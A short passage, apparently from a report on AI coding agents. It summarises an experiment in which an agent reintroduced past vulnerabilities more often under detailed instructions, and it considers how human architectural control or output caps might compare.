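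The closest evidence is an experiment in which Deng and colleagues had an agent rebuild features that had once been vulnerable. The old vulnerabilities came back more often when the agent was given detailed technical instructions, which left it fewer choices, than when it was given a short request. Having people make the architectural decisions, or capping daily output, could have a very different effect, since neither controls how the agent writes each function.
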